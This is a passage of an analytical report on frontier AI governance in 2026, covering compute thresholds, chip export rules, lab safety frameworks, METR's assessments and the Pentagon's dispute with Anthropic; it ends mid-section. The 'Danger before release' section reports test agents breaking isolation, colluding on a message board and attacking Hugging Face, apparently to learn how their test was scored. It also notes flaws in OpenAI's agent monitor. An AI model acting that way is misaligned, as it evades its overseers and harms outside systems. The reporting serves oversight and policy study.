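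*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. Yet a developer can get better results from a smaller model by having it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. The paper suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. These figures are illustrative, but reasoning models work on the same principle. Providers can probably recognise large-scale inference, so lawmakers could extend the rules to cover it.

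*Beyond Training* lists three other ways to stay under a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can refine a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand an existing model instead of training a new one.

Better algorithms make compute thresholds less effective, even when nobody is trying to avoid them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used less than half the compute of the European threshold and that GPT-5 stayed under the American one. Both estimates are uncertain, but R1 would have to have used 2.5 times the estimated compute to reach the European threshold.

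A fixed compute threshold becomes easy for the richest labs to reach. At 40% of peak speed, all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours.

Gupta and Reddie object to the whole approach. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on the compute that went into it. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun contains images for training a small model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie would define a weapon by its purpose and capabilities, and base controls on regularly updated tests of dangerous abilities.

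Their examples show that compute thresholds can't stop the military use of AI, but they are weaker evidence about frontier models, whose abilities are broad and hard to predict. A regulator can't run expensive tests on every model, so it needs a cheap way to choose which ones to test, and training compute is one of the few facts available before a model is finished. A threshold used this way doesn't have to measure danger, but it needs exceptions for narrow systems. Executive Order 14110 had one, a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

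### From selling chips to renting them

The United States regulated advanced chips before it regulated the companies that rent them out. Its export controls of October 2022 defined restricted chips by their processing power and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia and AMD then designed weaker chips for China, such as Nvidia's H800. A year later the Commerce Department closed some of the loopholes, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes.

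Rented chips remained a gap, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first serious attempt to involve providers in closing it. Besides reports from developers, it called for US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department's proposed rules of January 2024 did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include those operating at frontier scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the proposed identity checks were also based on an earlier order from January 2021.

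In the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a plan for controlling chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups: close allies would get chips fairly freely, rivals would get almost none, and most others would get a quota. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Operators of approved data centres would have had to meet security standards from January 2026, so providers would have had legal duties across much of the world.

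Compute providers never had to carry out the framework's requirements. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the parts that had restated older guidance were unclear during that period.

Customer checks returned in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips. The conditions listed by the law firm Pillsbury include testing of the chips by a US laboratory and a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users. The buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers, so that it doesn't give unauthorised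 people remote access.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies. The same rule covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

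According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add together the processing performance of data centres they have linked to work as one.

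At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that went into R1, and just over a year to reach the EU's threshold. A Chinese lab could still rent enough compute under the limit to train a model like R1, not counting the experiments that precede training, but it could not train anything close to a 2026 frontier model.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for something else. Centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one, or they risk losing future shipments. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American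 company.

This rule gives foreign providers a legal duty to know their customers, and they risk losing their supply of chips if they don't comply. It covers only part of the job that Heim and colleagues proposed. Providers have to find out who the customer is, who owns it and how much compute it gets, but not whether an American lab is training something dangerous. The rule also divides decisions about access among several government bodies. The Commerce Department grants the licences, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for AI.) The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the controls on model weights.

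### What the defence bill would add

Regulations can disappear when the president or the political mood changes, as the Diffusion Framework did. Congress is now close to putting several chip controls into statute through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

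*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the versions of two bills that negotiators had reached by early December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also addresses remote access through overseas data centres and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls into line.

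The Chip Security Act matters most for providers. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the text that a House committee passed in March. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and it could choose "periodic" audits, which give smugglers time to move chips back before an inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but the second weakness is easy to see, and surprise visits would fix it.

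Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House's text contained all three measures by 8 December and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. Support from both parties makes passage likely, though a similar measure was dropped from last year's bill after Nvidia, backed by the White House, lobbied against it.

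On 30 November, before the vote on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced that smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. These companies must accept the tracking to get the chips, so Nvidia is already imposing by contract part of what the Act would require by law.

### Landlord, investor and rival

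Compute providers would be better overseers of AI labs if they had no commercial interest in them, but most of Anthropic's providers compete with it, and three of them also have a stake in it. How much this matters depends on the oversight task.

A compute provider's stake in a lab matters least for security, since the provider doesn't want anyone to steal the lab's weights. Record-keeping is also fairly safe, because the provider needs accurate records to get paid. Verification is more sensitive, because SpaceX would have to study when and how a competitor trains to confirm that it is training a large model, and SpaceXAI would like to have that information.

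A compute provider's interests conflict most when it has to enforce a rule. If SpaceX suspended Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 for a month over a broken safety rule, it could lose up to $1.25 billion in rent, but it would also slow down a competitor. An outsider couldn't tell whether SpaceX had acted, or failed to act, because of safety, rent or rivalry.

Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to a few large providers and to customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That is a good answer to the worry about paperwork, but not to the worry about conflicts of interest, because those few customers are the ones that compete with the providers they rent from.

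A law could reduce the problem by leaving providers fewer decisions. It could specify what they record, require them to send those records to a regulator and not to their own AI divisions, and let officials or courts decide on suspensions. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules must also cover compute a company supplies to itself, so that Google couldn't escape them by calling Google DeepMind an internal user. But a regulator would then have to collect Google's records directly and employ people who understand them, which would be hard given the shortage of independent experts.

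No single provider has complete power over a large lab. Colossus 1 has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025, so losing it would hurt the company but not stop it. Anthropic would struggle to replace it quickly, since compute is scarce and rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026. To stop a lab altogether, a government would have to order all of the lab's providers to cut it off at once.

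Labs can also depend less on compute providers by owning their hardware. Besides leasing data centres, Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026, and OpenAI is reportedly interested in investing in its own compute. The more hardware labs own, the fewer outside providers can keep records on them or cut them off. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and Google would remain, but tracking software of the kind Congress wants can show where a chip is, not what it is computing.

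## What do the labs decide for themselves?

Only the lab knows in detail what its chips are computing. It also decides which dangers to look for in a new model and how much risk to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a safety framework that explains how they make these decisions. These frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The lab tests its models for these abilities and strengthens its safeguards when a model has them. The table shows the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and what the company plans to do at each, whatever its competitors do. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

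| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Filter dangerous requests, control which trusted users get exemptions, protect the weights |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It could replace one of the few experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend these protections to more kinds of use and warn policymakers about specific threats |
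| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report its abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors it |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | Log all critical development work, research stronger security, get an outside review |

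Since 2024, Anthropic has relied on written arguments about how close a model is to a threshold, rather than on tests fixed in advance, because its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. This keeps the tests up to date, but an outsider can't repeat a set test to show that the company broke its own rule.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve it and make the final decision on developing and releasing models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in running the company. The board and the trustees must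 approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway.

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Control is also concentrated inside the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares. The founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the trustees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

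OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two main levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee supervises their decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that its tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

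### The promise to pause

Anthropic's framework used to be stricter. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't build them, it had to hold the model back, even if competitors went ahead. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February with a version without this unconditional commitment.

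Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter on its own. Its reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one lab pauses and the others don't, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

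Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it believes it no longer has a lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match their precautions before continuing.

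Most likely, neither of these situations will arise. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place in Artificial Analysis's September results, so a clear lead would be hard to show, and the other obligation no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

The argument against pausing alone has some merit, because customers would move to other labs and the dangerous research would continue. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. Anthropic accepts this, and its policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

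Until that happens, the company has strong commercial reasons to continue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved "closing the loop", its term for having its models help build better models. Following this plan would therefore bring Anthropic closer to the fourth threshold in its own safety policy.

### Anthropic's November threshold

Anthropic considers that threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, and if automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. The earlier pace is the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, and doubling it means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold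 (9 × 9).

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

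In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had done so. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

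The announcement didn't commit Anthropic to stopping anything. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) describes the earlier filing, in which the company said it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to keep humans in control. Some duties in the current policy are open to interpretation. For example, Anthropic must get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge what the policy requires.

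### What METR could see

METR had examined the same question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

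Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

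METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold year, compute still grows threefold, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If compute doesn't grow faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Making algorithms progress two to three times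 as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra raises this to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by early November.

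The public can't check the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and the report opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them.

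Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from officials bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers access without the company's consent.

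There was another limit besides redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part halfway through. METR had at least seen the redacted evidence, but it didn't get far enough on the compute question to reach a conclusion.

Despite its access, METR (2026) found in a May review that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

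Still, METR itself noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Evaluators and labs also hire the same kind of people. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Labs have sometimes let METR publish more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified. The report was about whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and information about that is probably less useful to competitors than details of how to speed up research.

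Anthropic has also given outside evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October the company began giving a METR team much the same access as employees. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings.

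### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI scored the test. A lawsuit from California and questions from the European Commission followed.

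The attack happened during a lab's own testing, before any decision about release. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

Anthropic's policy covers models that only its own staff use. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. The model may already be in use during that time, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

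### Decisions that states usually make

Governments normally decide who may have technology that threatens national security. In April 2026, Anthropic made such a decision itself when it kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the public. It gave the model to selected defenders so they could find and fix flaws in their systems first. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by UK AISI.

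Giving defenders a head start makes sense, and a public agency might well have chosen the same policy. But an agency would normally have to explain whom it chose to protect and why, while a company doesn't. The head start was also short, since by July anyone could use Kimi K3, which had considerable hacking ability too.

On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the US government first, didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first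 half of 2027.

Publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. But keeping the methods secret leaves most organisations unable to judge which of their systems to replace first. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned the details from the United States and confirmed that the discovery was real and affected algorithms now in use. A country without such close ties to Washington has to wait for whatever the companies or the US government choose to share. The labs decided who would learn the details and in what order, although people everywhere rely on the weak algorithms.

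### The limits that OpenAI proposes

Some lab leaders now want common rules. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

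Such an agreement needs a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A lower number means better predictions. An evaluator could calculate this single number without designing a new test for every dangerous ability.

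Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. A perplexity limit would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful answers and actions. That training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction, so a lab could stay within the limit while its agents became more dangerous.

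Kaplan's objections are a strong case against using perplexity alone, but they don't rule out agreed limits. Tests that included hacking and automated research would be harder to game, though the labs would have to keep updating them. Whatever the tests measure, somebody has to check the competing labs' results. Without such checks, a promise to obey the limits would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise to pause, which the company withdrew when it no longer wanted to be bound alone.

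### Would competing overseers be strict?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee labs. A lab could choose to join one, which would certify the lab if it met a higher standard of care. A certified lab would be protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits for damages, when customers misused its models. A lab that didn't join would remain under ordinary law.

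Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies rather than individual models. Labs update their weights almost every week, and a threshold set for today's frontier will soon cover much smaller developers. An overseer of the company could examine research practices and models that the lab uses only internally. It could also pass safety information between labs that might break competition law by exchanging it directly.

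Several overseers could try different methods and compete on cost and quality, and Ball argues that nobody yet knows which method works best. But a lab has a reason to choose the least demanding overseer. Suppose a strict overseer costs a lab $200 million a year in delays and staff time, and a lax one costs $20 million. If certificates from both bring the same legal protection, the lab saves $180 million a year by choosing the lax one.

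Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom include the government's power over licences. If the government closed a lax overseer and its clients lost a year's protection, the $180 million saving would no longer be worthwhile once the yearly chance of closure rose above 9%. That threat would be believable only if officials could recognise lax oversight before an accident. They would need some of the same expertise whose scarcity led Ball to propose private overseers.

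The small number of labs makes it riskier for an overseer to depend on their fees. With only two or three companies at the frontier, an overseer that offended one could lose a third or half of its income. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments. Many investments with top ratings later failed. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose income and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This would exclude a body that only certified frontier labs and got all its income from their fees.

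A government could weaken the conflict by assigning overseers to labs and paying the overseers from a fund to which every lab contributed. Labs could then no longer choose the overseer most likely to certify them. This would also reduce some of the competition on cost that Ball wants, but the government could still compare overseers' methods and give more work to those that found the most problems.

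The protection on offer also wouldn't cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to harm caused by customers and no customer directed OpenAI's agents to attack. A lab would remain liable for such an incident whether or not it joined, so the protection gives it no direct reason to open its internal tests to an overseer. A strict overseer could require this access for certification, but a lab that objected could switch to one that didn't.

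## What happened when the US government stepped in?

Private overseers are still only a proposal, and in 2026 the US government intervened directly. It excluded Anthropic from military work, invited labs to submit new models for a classified review, and ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. The exclusion and the order relied on supplier and export laws that Congress had passed years before ChatGPT existed.

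### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

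That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

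Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. These were mostly claims about what the product could safely do, though Anthropic added that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

The main issue for the Pentagon was who decides how the military uses AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), did not want any supplier to have a veto over the military. In January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if officials called them in real time to ask. No commander would want to depend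 on such a call during an operation. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might instead force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to produce for national defence. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

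Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic's access to compute as well as its sales. The company gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Because few companies own enough compute for a frontier lab, and many of those work for the government, an order to contractors could cripple a lab without regulating it.

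### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. One law, from 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The secretary must first find in writing that no milder measure would work. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged its use in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

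| Measure against Anthropic | Basis | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Claude | President's post on social media | Lin stopped agencies from carrying it out |
| Military contractors may not do business with Anthropic | Hegseth's post on social media | Lin found that no law authorised it |
| Exclusion from sensitive military systems | 2010 law | Lin struck it down |
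| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 law | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

Lin had temporarily blocked the measures since March, and ruled on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. Lin concluded that officials didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur and had punished it for criticising them, violating its right to free speech. They had also given it no chance to respond beforehand.

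On 25 September 2026, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* took the opposite view. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. The judges held that the President and the secretary must balance the technology's risks.

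The rulings conflict less than their wording suggests, because the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also had to rule on an order to every federal agency and a ban on dealings between private companies. Those two measures are much harder to defend as military purchasing decisions.

The courts also emphasised different facts about how much control a lab keeps over a model it has delivered. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it. The two limits on use existed only in the contract and could not be enforced technically. The government eventually dropped its argument about remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. But the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it.

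The D.C. Circuit majority pointed to restrictions within Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

An army has good reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order, or that testers can't fully understand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But both concerns apply to every lab's models, and Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

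Critics of the appeals ruling argue that it stretches a law about sabotage to cover an ordinary contract dispute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision, even though Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what might make them a supply chain risk.

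On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

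In April, after each court had made its first decision, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts and that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use it for other work, and the rest of the government could keep using it. The final rulings left this largely unchanged.

### Who sets the limits on military use?

Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. A lab and the military can each still refuse a sale on the other's terms. Lin noted that her ruling did not prevent the government from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

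But a lab that refuses alone loses a customer without changing what the military does. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Contract terms can restrain a government only if every lab with a good enough model insists on them. That is easier to imagine when there are few labs, though an agreement among competitors on what to refuse the government could raise competition law problems. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it used, and could outlast a change of secretary.

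The government found it hard to do without Anthropic. Lin cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking agency, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. Her court had suspended the President's ban by then, but nothing required the NSA to adopt the model. Because there are so few frontier labs, a government may want a supplier's next product even after publicly declaring that supplier hostile.

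### The executive order of 2 June

Models like Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders fix them, also changed the administration's approach to oversight. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and generally opposed new rules. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that gives security agencies a part in reviewing models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by a law firm, explains how the review works:

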